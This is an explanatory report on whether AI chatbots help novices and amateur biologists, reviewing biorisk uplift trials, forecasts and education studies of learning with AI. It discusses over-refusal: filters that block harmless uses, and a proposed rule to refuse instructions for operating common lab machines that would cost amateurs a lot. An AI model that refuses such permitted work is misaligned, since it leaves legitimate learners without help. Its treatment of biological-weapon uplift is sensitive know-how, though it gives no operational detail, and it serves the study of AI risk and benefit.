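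Company trials show some gains for trained biologists. In its April 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that biologists with doctoral-level training who used the model made an average of 4.3 critical errors on a written exercise, compared with 6.6 for a group using an earlier model. They also did significantly better than a group with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete result, and a separate panel of experts gave the model's help a median rating of 2 out of 4.

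Several of those experts also found that the model helped most where the user knew least, which complicates the claim that trained people gain most. One warned that this might be an illusion, because people are bad at noticing errors outside their own field. If the gain is real, a virologist may get less from AI than a chemist who is new to virology, and many amateurs are in the chemist's position.

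People who worry more about beginners point to how many there are and what might motivate them. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism is rare mostly because it is technically difficult, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. It therefore favors prioritizing measures that keep those means from poorly resourced people, including better safeguards on AI. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* draws a comparison with mass shooters in the United States, who typically have no special expertise or resources. These arguments are plausible, but someone willing to shoot people may not have the patience for months of laboratory work that will probably fail.

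Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a survey of more than 100 security experts, in which 70% said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. The experts saw the chief threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and for states. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, think AI safety work focuses too heavily on the lone attacker with a virus and neglects states and terrorist groups.

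Anthropic has moved towards taking seriously both well-resourced attackers and people with a basic technical background. In its June 2026 system card, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's assessment now centres on experts because the company already assumes that the model can help people with basic training make known weapons. MCNAIR asks for more trials with people.

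Both positions can be true. AI could help experts first, but beginners could eventually add more to the risk if AI becomes able to help them complete every stage. The two sides disagree mainly about how close AI is to doing that, and trials with beginners provide the most direct evidence.

### What this means for restrictions on lay users

If experts are the main concern, restricting amateurs does little good, and a company could make things worse by using credentials to decide whom to trust. It would then favor people like the scientists in Anthropic's five cases, who had the right training and positions, over a community laboratory member with no degree, who is less able to do anything dangerous. The company would need to look at what professionals do with their access as well as who they are.

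If the number of beginners is the main concern, there is a good case for restricting some answers for the general public, and it is strongest for answers that help with the hardest stages. Making an easy stage slightly harder reduces the risk only slightly, and it hurts amateurs a lot because most of what they want to know is basic. In the earlier example, reducing a weak actor's chance of success at one easy stage from 90% to 80% would lower the overall risk by about a ninth. Withholding help that makes success at the hardest stage ten times more likely would prevent a tenfold increase in the overall risk.

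The beginners in this argument are also a different group from amateur biologists. Righetti's 20 million science graduates and 200 million others are mostly people who have never thought of visiting a community laboratory, and the organised amateur movement is tiny by comparison. Suppose a company gave fuller access to 5,000 amateurs, roughly the size of the DIYbio Google Group, and one person in a million would misuse it. The expected number of misusers among them would be 0.005. If amateurs were a hundred times more likely to misuse it, the number would still be only 0.5.

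That calculation no longer holds if people who mean harm join the amateurs to get access. The risk would then depend less on how trustworthy amateurs are and more on how hard it is to pass for one. Having to join a supervised community laboratory is a real obstacle, unlike ticking a box marked "hobbyist". There is therefore a reasonable case for restricting the most dangerous help for anonymous users while giving fuller access to amateurs whom somebody knows. The case for treating amateur biology itself as the threat is weak.

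## Trials of AI help for beginners

Researchers can test part of the worry about beginners by putting people with little experience in a laboratory, giving half of them AI and counting how many in each group succeed. The tasks have to be harmless, so these trials measure general laboratory skill and leave out much else that an attack would require. The largest trial, in 2025, found much less benefit from AI than experts had predicted. But in another study, using AI models from about the same time, beginners did far better on written and computer tasks when they had AI.

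### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit beginners and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use AI and the internet, while the other can use only the internet and serves as the baseline for measuring uplift. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent, patience and everything else that affects success, including things nobody measured.

The people who score the results should not know which group a sample came from, because a scorer who expects AI to help may score the AI group more generously. This is called blinding. Participants can't be blinded, because they know whether they have a chatbot. Careful researchers also register their main measure of success in advance, so that they can't pick the most flattering one afterwards.

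Researchers often report the result as a risk ratio, *p*₁/*p*₀, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is often something bad. A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled the success rate. Another set of volunteers would have given a somewhat different ratio, so researchers also report an interval, usually at the 95% level. This is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If it runs from 0.5 to 3, the data are consistent with anything from AI halving the success rate to AI tripling it.

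A ratio can also make a small gain look large. Success rates that rise from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 80% both give a risk ratio of 2, but the gains are 1 and 40 percentage points.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 beginners spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but many knew some biology, since most were undergraduates and half came from the biological sciences.

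Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The internet group could read online forums but not post questions, and the organisers blocked AI tools on its computers. Neither group could email or message outsiders for help.

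The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher. For each task they received a goal without instructions and had to work out which method, equipment and materials they needed. They could try as often as they liked. The warm-up task was handling small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were culturing cells, molecular cloning (which involves assembling DNA) and producing a harmless virus, and the fifth task was measuring RNA. Two couriers collected the samples, and the team mixed samples from both groups before blinded staff tested them.

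The main measure of success was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, for a risk ratio of 0.79 with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results showed no sign that AI helped people complete the tasks, but they are compatible with anything from a success rate about three-quarters lower with AI to one more than twice as high.

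The results for single tasks were a little better for AI. The team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives these success rates:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid handling | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

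The difference was clearest in cell culture, where 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The *P* value for the difference in success rates was 0.059, just above the customary limit of 0.05. This means that if AI made no difference, chance would give the AI group a lead at least this large about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of AI users succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the others (*P* = 0.025). The result for all 153 participants is more reliable, because people may drop out for reasons connected with the help they were getting.

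Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately, which made at least one good result more likely by chance. If the tests were independent and AI made no difference, at least one would reach a *P* value as low as 0.059 up to about a fifth of the time. The cell culture result is promising but needs to be replicated.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which treats the effects of AI on different tasks as related but not identical and allows for some participants being more able than others. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio is 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps. This is probably the most useful estimate from the trial. It suggests that AI from mid-2025 gave beginners a modest benefit and probably did not triple their success rate. But the researchers chose this analysis only after the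 trial, because so few people had completed the tasks.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the control group. This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so a few extra people who get started can raise the completion rates for every later step. When they modelled how far people got, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI had helped, depending on the task. AI seems to have helped people start tasks and get further with them, even though it did little to help them finish.

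### Low power

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Active Site planned for high power, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. The plan assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. For 90% power in the type of test the researchers used, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

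*n* ≈ 8.56 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

With the planned success rates, this gives about 72 people per group, close to the 75 the team wanted. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. If AI doubled the odds of success (the number of successes for each failure), the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12.3%, and the formula would give about 440 people per group. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

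So few people finished the sequence that the main result would have reversed if two more AI users had done so, with the AI group ahead by 7.8% to 6.6%.

The core sequence results also depended on how often the same people succeeded at different tasks. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed the sequence. If success at these two tasks were unrelated, about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the AI group would have completed both. The actual figures were higher in both groups, and the internet group's was higher than the AI group's. Evidently the same few people tended to do well at everything, and slightly more of them happened to be in the internet group. This is a good reason to take the results for single tasks seriously, even though the core sequence was the registered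 measure.

The single-task results don't cleanly separate the effect of AI on one task from its effect on another, because participants chose how to divide their time and the organisers released the tasks on different dates. An AI user who spent an extra week on cell culture, for example, had less time for cloning.

By contrast, the three-day task in the ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was too easy to separate the groups. After the four-to-three result on the second attempt, a laboratory test by Romero-Severson and colleagues confirmed the intended product for three AI users and two people in the internet group. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have hidden part of the AI's effect.

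Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because other tasks leave little room for AI to improve results. The Active Site trial met this condition and still had too few successes in either group. The Los Alamos team also thinks researchers should focus less on statistical significance and more on watching where people go wrong. With only ten participants, the team had little choice, but the advice is sensible for larger trials too. Their volunteers complained that the model's long, overly detailed answers slowed them down, a problem that a success rate alone would not reveal.

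### Results that surprised the forecasters

Before the Active Site results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for the core sequence was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%.

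The virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed with the internet alone. But their forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, which is almost exactly what Hong and colleagues' model estimates for the core sequence (a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35). The superforecasters' forecasts imply a doubling. The virologists' closer match may be a coincidence, given the wide interval and the small number of virologists.

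The forecasters had also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise their estimates, to a median of 0.7%, if a future trial found that 25% of an AI group succeeded compared with 5% of an internet group.

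The participants were also unimpressed with AI. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People who used several models may have divided their votes among them, which would slightly understate how helpful they found AI. But AI users became less convinced over the eight weeks that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the AI users were not simply more tired of the work. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may be better than text at showing how to keep work sterile or what healthy cells look like.

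### Written and computer tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much AI helps beginners with biology tasks that can be done without lab work. They used eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming problems that could take up to 13 hours. Participants could choose from several AI models, including some used in the Active Site trial.

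The beginners fell into two groups. Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. This design compares each person with themselves, so differences in ability matter less, but ten people are a small sample for generalizing about beginners. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long computer task, either with AI or without it.

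Zhang and colleagues report that beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. Beginners with AI did better on seven of the eight task sets. On one test of virology troubleshooting, their average score was 0.277, compared with 0.051 for those without AI.

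On that test, AI-assisted beginners also beat the experts, who scored 0.222. They beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts could use the internet but not AI or help from colleagues, and they had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The beginners were allowed more time, so the comparison shows that with AI and extra time they could answer some written questions better than experts, but not that they had become as capable as experts.

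The exception among the eight task sets was a long virology design task, on which the internet group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues think this left AI with less to add, because participants had to interpret information rather than find it. This explanation is uncertain because the task also had some technical problems, including a missing section in the participants' instructions, but it fits the idea that uplift depends on what people already have.

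### Why AI helped more at the desk

Some of the difference between the two studies comes from how they report their results. The desk study's 4.16 is a ratio of odds, while Active Site's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. Scores without AI were also very low in the desk study, which makes its ratio larger. AI raised scores by about 12 percentage points in the desk study and by an average of 5 across the five laboratory tasks. In cell culture the gain was 13.5 points, slightly more than in the desk study.

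The main laboratory measure was also stricter. Participants had to complete three tasks to count as a success, so a beginner who finished most of the cloning task counted as a failure, while people working at a desk earned credit for each question. This difference in scoring exaggerates the gap between the desk and laboratory results, but AI users' average gain at the desk was still more than twice as large as in the laboratory.

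Lack of hands-on skill is only part of the explanation for the rest. AI appeared to help most with cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. It did not help people finish the cloning task, where much of the difficulty was in analysing data and choosing materials. If hands-on skill were the whole explanation, AI should have helped less with cell culture and more with cloning.

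Rodriguez and colleagues looked more closely at where the cloning attempts failed. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several options that happened to include the right ones. The participants' notebooks showed that 27 used a wrong combination in their final attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 of the 60 with a plan that could work, and 12 of them succeeded.

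Of the 65 AI users who failed at cloning, 48 either had no workable plan in their final attempt or never requested materials. The other 17 failed despite having a workable plan. Hands-on skill was a barrier for them, and it might have stopped many of the 48 as well. But most of the 65 failed before laboratory skill could make the difference, in a part of the task that people could do entirely on a computer. These figures cover only the AI group, so they do not show whether the internet group planned better.

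This evidence suggests that beginners have difficulty spotting errors. The models often gave wrong advice about cloning, and people without training had little chance of noticing. AI users made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. AI users in the desk study were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain of an answer, their average accuracy was only about 45%. The figure was about 35% for people without AI, so AI reduced overconfidence but left it high.

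An undetected error also has worse consequences in a laboratory than on a test, because believing wrong advice about materials can waste a week. Zhang and colleagues found that beginners who deferred more to AI did better on the study's questions. Deferring is reasonable when the AI is right more often than the user, but in the Active Site trial it would have led people to order the wrong materials.

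The evidence that beginners used the models poorly is mixed. On most of the desk tests, the best AI model scored higher alone than beginners did with AI. On one test of molecular biology, for example, AI alone scored 0.492 and beginners with AI scored 0.253, so the beginners were not using all of its ability. The main exception was a test on which beginners with AI beat every model, but a few participants had found that test's questions posted online.

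AI users in the laboratory may have benefited less than they could have because they used the models poorly. For example, 40% never uploaded a picture, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. People who used AI more did not do significantly better at cell culture, but this is weak evidence against the explanation, because people may have asked more questions when they were struggling. To test it properly, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen half of the AI users much more thoroughly and compare the results.

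Test questions also leave out some of the hardest parts of asking for help. An expert has written each question clearly, in the right vocabulary, and included the relevant facts. A beginner whose cells have died must first notice which facts might matter. Trained scientists have less trouble with this, yet Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that they use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Inexperience therefore can't explain the whole gap, and some of it probably exists because so much laboratory work is physical.

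The best-supported explanation for the cloning results is that beginners got wrong advice and could not recognise it. Hands-on skill matters too, but the trial can't show how much, because so many people never had a workable plan to carry out.

### What newer models might change

All these trials used models from 2025 or earlier. Tests of newer models with trained biologists have involved written work, and nobody appears to have published a newer laboratory trial with beginners. The Active Site results are therefore still the best evidence about laboratory work, although the models they used are now well out of date.

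Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly written questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tests no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk.

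Of the 60 AI users who requested cloning materials, 29 had a workable plan, and 41% of those 29 succeeded. If all 60 had received a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, a rough calculation suggests that about 25 people would have finished instead of 12, for a success rate of 32% compared with 18% in the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan with the older models may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, better advice could produce a much larger uplift than the trial found, even without any improvement in hands-on skill.

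After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Those predictions look low given Rodriguez and colleagues' findings, although cloning is only one of the three core tasks.

In its June launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that models as capable as Fable 5 pose "a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors" because of their abilities in cybersecurity and biology research. This is compatible with the results of the Active Site trial, which measured how much models from a year earlier helped an average beginner working alone. A malicious actor might have scientific training, money or colleagues, and could be dangerous even if the average beginner gained very little.

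Anthropic's statement is also a judgement about what could happen, and it should not replace a measured success rate. A company that has to decide on safeguards before launch has good reason to act on such a judgement, because a laboratory trial would take months. But readers cannot tell from the statement how many beginners could complete physical work with Fable 5, or how much of the benefit would remain with the filters on. The 2025 trials can't answer these questions either. Active Site removed the filters from its models. In the desk study, 89.6% of AI users gave no indication of trouble with safeguards, but those were the safeguards of 2025, and people may have had no trouble only because their questions didn't trigger them.

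### Regular trials

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, proposes running similar trials about twice a year. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, he explains that companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a laboratory trial takes many weeks. Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial. Under his proposal, companies would keep using quick written tests for each release, and the regular trials would show how well those tests predict what people can do in a laboratory.

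The trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti compares with an estimated $0.4 million for a leading virology test and $2.9 million for another set of biology tests. He thinks a shortage of people able to run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money, since this one took four people more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing another AI model is fairly cheap once the participants are in place. Adding participants would presumably cost more, and because the first trial had low statistical power, later ones will probably need many more people, easier tasks or more time.

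Righetti has an interest in the proposal, since he helped to run the trial and uses the post to recruit staff for Active Site, but the argument for repeating the trial is strong. A single result from 2025 can't show a trend, and a second trial with the same tasks could be compared with the first. It could also record whether beginners noticed wrong advice, which would help to distinguish poor judgement from a lack of manual skill. The same data would help to estimate what honest learners gain, as well as what dishonest ones might gain.

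Twice-yearly trials would still produce results after a model's release. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last session. Righetti accepts this delay where a company can tighten its safeguards later and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. He acknowledges that the approach fails for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models.

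## Measuring the benefit side

AI users in the Active Site trial succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than participants who had only the internet. That result is a possible warning sign in a biosecurity trial, but a community laboratory that teaches cell culture would welcome it. The most careful trials of AI help for beginners in biology were designed to measure risk, so anyone who wants to know what amateurs gain has to reinterpret those trials or use evidence from other fields, mainly education.

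### One result, two readings

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that uplift matters for understanding both "scientific acceleration and dual-use risk". But by the end of their introduction, they present beginners' improvement as enlarging the pool of people who could attempt misuse. In his post for METR, Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that future trials might find, and discusses what it would mean for biosecurity. If a new teaching method raised the pass rate by that much, teachers would consider it a benefit and recommend the method to others.

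The two readings also conflict when AI makes no difference. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic as showing "No evidence of uplift". That result would reassure a safety team, but a teacher would conclude that the AI didn't help or that eight people were too few to tell.

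*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which beginners had five hours to plan a dangerous laboratory project using either the new Beam model or an existing one, Kimi K3. Beam's users scored lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. The developer used the result as one measure of the risk that releasing Beam would add, so a low score counted in the model's favour. But if Beam's users scored lower because it explains biology badly, it would also be less helpful to students, and only a trial with harmless tasks could show that.

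Even the word "uplift" can determine in advance whether readers see a result as a benefit or a risk. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, uses it for any increase in human performance from AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute describes uplift studies as tests of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks.

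This affects the safeguards that researchers propose. Romero-Severson and colleagues noticed that AI confused their volunteers about laboratory equipment, and suggested that companies might reduce risk by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common machines. Beginners in a community laboratory would lose a lot, since they often need to know how a machine works. The paper does ask researchers to record how they could encourage beneficial use, but a trial needs a way to score that use.

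### What companies report as benefits

Companies publish evidence of benefits, but most of it concerns experts or AI that does the scientific thinking itself. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a harmless experiment in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a common laboratory method. Scientists tested the changes and gave GPT-5 the results, which it used to propose more. The best combination was 79 times as efficient as the standard method. The experiment therefore compared one method with another, and trained people did all the physical work. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would help a beginner get the standard method to work at all.

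A 2026 project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks needed even less human labour. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that an AI model designed experiments for an automated laboratory and used the results to improve them. Few amateurs have such a laboratory. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, the benefits it described for biology were also in research, including new hypotheses from its models.

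Companies have some measures of how often a model or filter turns away a reasonable request. In its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal, but for requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. In a passage on cybersecurity in the later card for Fable 5.1, it acknowledges that its filters will continue to block some harmless uses. These measures don't record how much a refusal set the person back, which might be anything from a minute's reading to a month's work.

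To measure that loss, researchers would need three groups: one with the full model, one with the same model with filters, and one with only the internet. If *p*₁ is the success rate with the full model and *p*ᶠ the rate with filters, the filters lower users' success rate by *p*₁ − *p*ᶠ.

### Completing a harmless project

The most obvious outcome to record is whether people complete a task they might reasonably want to do. In a laboratory class, staff who don't know which students had AI could test the finished samples against a standard set in advance. They should score the product as well as the steps, because some volunteers in the Los Alamos pilot completed every step without making the intended product.

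The right control depends on whom the AI is meant to help. For someone working alone at home, it is the internet, including forums where they can post questions. The Active Site trial blocked posting, which probably left its control group worse off than a hobbyist who uses forums. For a class, the control is the usual class with its usual teacher. AI could do well against the first control and badly against the second, so a company could mislead readers by reporting only one of the comparisons.

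Much amateur biology needs no laboratory. Researchers could ask patients to explain a paper about their own disease and have specialists mark the explanations, or compare volunteers' beetle identifications with an expert's. The right measure depends on whether the aim is learning or a useful result. If AI names every beetle correctly, the volunteer may have learned nothing, but a biodiversity database still gains accurate records.

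### Knowledge that remains without the AI

Education researchers often take the AI away before they test people, because homework done with a chatbot reveals little about what the student knows. In the study closest to an amateur reading up on biology, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (gene editing, carbon capture or blockchain) and write an essay on it. Some students were randomly assigned to use AI, while the others had resources such as Google, Wikipedia and the college library.

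On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, though the evidence for this was weaker (*P* = 0.068). Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, since the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations when Contractor and Reyes left out students who admitted breaking the rules. They found no cheating on the later test.

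Both groups rated their own knowledge about equally, so a questionnaire about how much people had learned would have missed the gain.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) also reports better learning, in a much larger trial of 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and classes received them either immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). They had no detectable effect on engagement or course ratings, which is another reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of learning.

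The courses covered subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The instructors had technical support and knew their students, so the trial tested a teacher with AI rather than a chatbot alone. It is good evidence about using AI in a community laboratory's classes, but much weaker evidence about someone studying at home.

Other trials found that AI made learning worse. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial of AI for mathematics practice with nearly a thousand high school students. An ordinary chatbot raised students' practice grades by 48%, but after it was taken away, their grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had it. A version with prompts designed to protect learning raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm. Both versions would have looked successful if the trial had measured only practice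 grades.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller loss among adults solving fractions. The second experiment, which corrected a problem with how the first had excluded people, analysed results from 585 participants. Half had an AI assistant that had been given the answers. After it was removed, this group solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% in the control group. The session took about 15 minutes and nobody earned more for correct answers, so some people may simply have lost interest.

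How people used the AI helps reconcile these results. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Among Contractor and Reyes's students, those who had AI do the work wrote much better essays than the control group at first, but had no advantage a week later. People in both studies chose how to use the AI, so the comparison does not prove that asking for hints caused the better results. But Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to different versions of the AI and found a similar pattern.

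Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies. Amateurs will therefore probably learn somewhat more with AI on average, but those who let it do their thinking may learn less. A biology trial should test this by asking people to repeat a practical task without AI weeks later. A written test alone would be weak evidence of whether they could keep cells alive. The Active Site trial couldn't test this, because its AI users kept their chatbots throughout.

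Retention can also understate the benefit. Someone who will always have a chatbot may not need to memorise everything, just as most people no longer memorise telephone numbers, though they still need to know enough to recognise when the chatbot is wrong.

### Safe practice and noticing mistakes

Community laboratories already have simple tests of safe practice, such as Makespace's entry test, that could serve as outcomes in a trial. Newcomers could prepare with either AI or the usual written materials, and an assessor who did not know which they had used could score them. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend recording the number and types of mistakes at each stage, which would show whether AI users make fewer mistakes or just different ones.

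To test whether people notice errors, researchers could put harmless mistakes into some of the instructions and give the same instructions to a control group without a chatbot to consult. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest mislabelling samples to make a task harder for people without AI, and a benefit trial could do the same to see who notices. The score should penalise false alarms, for example by subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate. If 10 instructions are faulty and 10 are sound, someone who questions 8 of the faulty ones and 2 of the sound ones scores 0.6, while someone who questions all 20 scores 0.

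People may behave more carefully when they know someone is assessing them, and those who score well on a quiz may still be careless when they're tired. Counting real accidents would avoid both problems, but serious accidents are too rare for a trial of a few hundred people to measure.

### Time and money

Time saved is hard to measure when some people never finish. If researchers average only the successful attempts, an AI that helps slower learners succeed can appear to slow people down. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem in their cell culture estimate by comparing the average time without success over the whole study period, including people who never succeeded.

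Researchers should also count the time lost to bad advice. One scientist interviewed for *Beyond the Desk*, who operates on trained rats, feared that a single AI mistake could waste ten hours of surgery and months of training. If AI saves *s* hours on a task but has a chance *q* of causing a mistake that wastes *L* hours, the average saving is *s* − *qL*. An AI that saves two hours but has a 5% chance of wasting 60 sets its user back an hour on average. The same calculation works for money if it includes subscriptions and ruined materials.

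For someone who wants to learn, saving time can be a drawback. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links AI use with less study time on mathematics problems and less knowledge. It uses logs from a commercial learning platform, without random assignment, so it is weaker evidence than the trials. AI does not always save time, either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who learned a new programming tool with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. A hobbyist who enjoys the evening in the laboratory might not want to finish faster anyway.

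### Who gains

An average can hide the effect on the people for whom access matters most. Researchers should report results separately for people with and without a biology education, and for people with and without a teacher or colleagues to ask. They should compare each group with similar people who lack AI. Contractor and Reyes found that AI mainly raised scores in the middle of the range, with little change at the top or bottom. But their students attended a selective American college and most already used AI, so they may not resemble people with fewer opportunities.

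Hong and colleagues checked whether AI helped people more with cell culture depending on their reasoning ability, prior biology experience or prior AI experience. They found no clear differences, but 153 people are too few to rule them out. Detecting a difference in uplift between two equally large groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall uplift of the same size. A researcher who compares enough groups will also eventually find one that, by chance, seems to gain a lot.

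In Contractor and Reyes's study, about 30% of students with access to AI did not use it while studying. The 7.2-point gain is the effect of having access, which is more relevant to a company deciding whom to give access. The estimated effect of using AI is 10.4 points, which is more relevant to a learner deciding whether to use it.

### How large would a class trial have to be?

Suppose that 55% of people in a harmless cell culture class complete their project without AI, and the organisers hope that AI will raise this to 69%. This is about the difference that Hong and colleagues saw. The organisers want an 80% chance of detecting it at the customary 5% significance level, with a two-sided test because AI could also make results worse. The formula for the planned size of the Active Site trial works here too, with 7.85 in place of 8.56 because the power and the type of test are different.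 For each group it gives

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.69 × 0.31 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.69 − 0.55)² ≈ 185

A standard correction for the fact that the number of successes is always a whole number raises this to about 200 people per group. If the class trial had 77 people in each group, the size of Active Site's AI group, it would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect, which would require about 330 people per group.

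These figures assume that people work independently. In a real class, they share a teacher and help each other. If the organisers assign whole classes to AI, they should therefore multiply the number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people in a class and *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between classes. With 12 people per class and *ρ* = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.55, so the trial needs about 310 people, or 26 classes, in each group. One community laboratory could not manage that, but a network of them might over a few years. Li and colleagues had enough classes because 19 universities took part.

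Test scores can make a trial more efficient because they distinguish people who narrowly fail from people who learn nothing. Detecting a gain of *d* standard deviations takes about 15.7/*d*² people per group, so a gain of 0.28 again requires about 200. If the organisers also test everyone beforehand, and those scores correlate at 0.7 with the final ones, the trial needs about half as many people.

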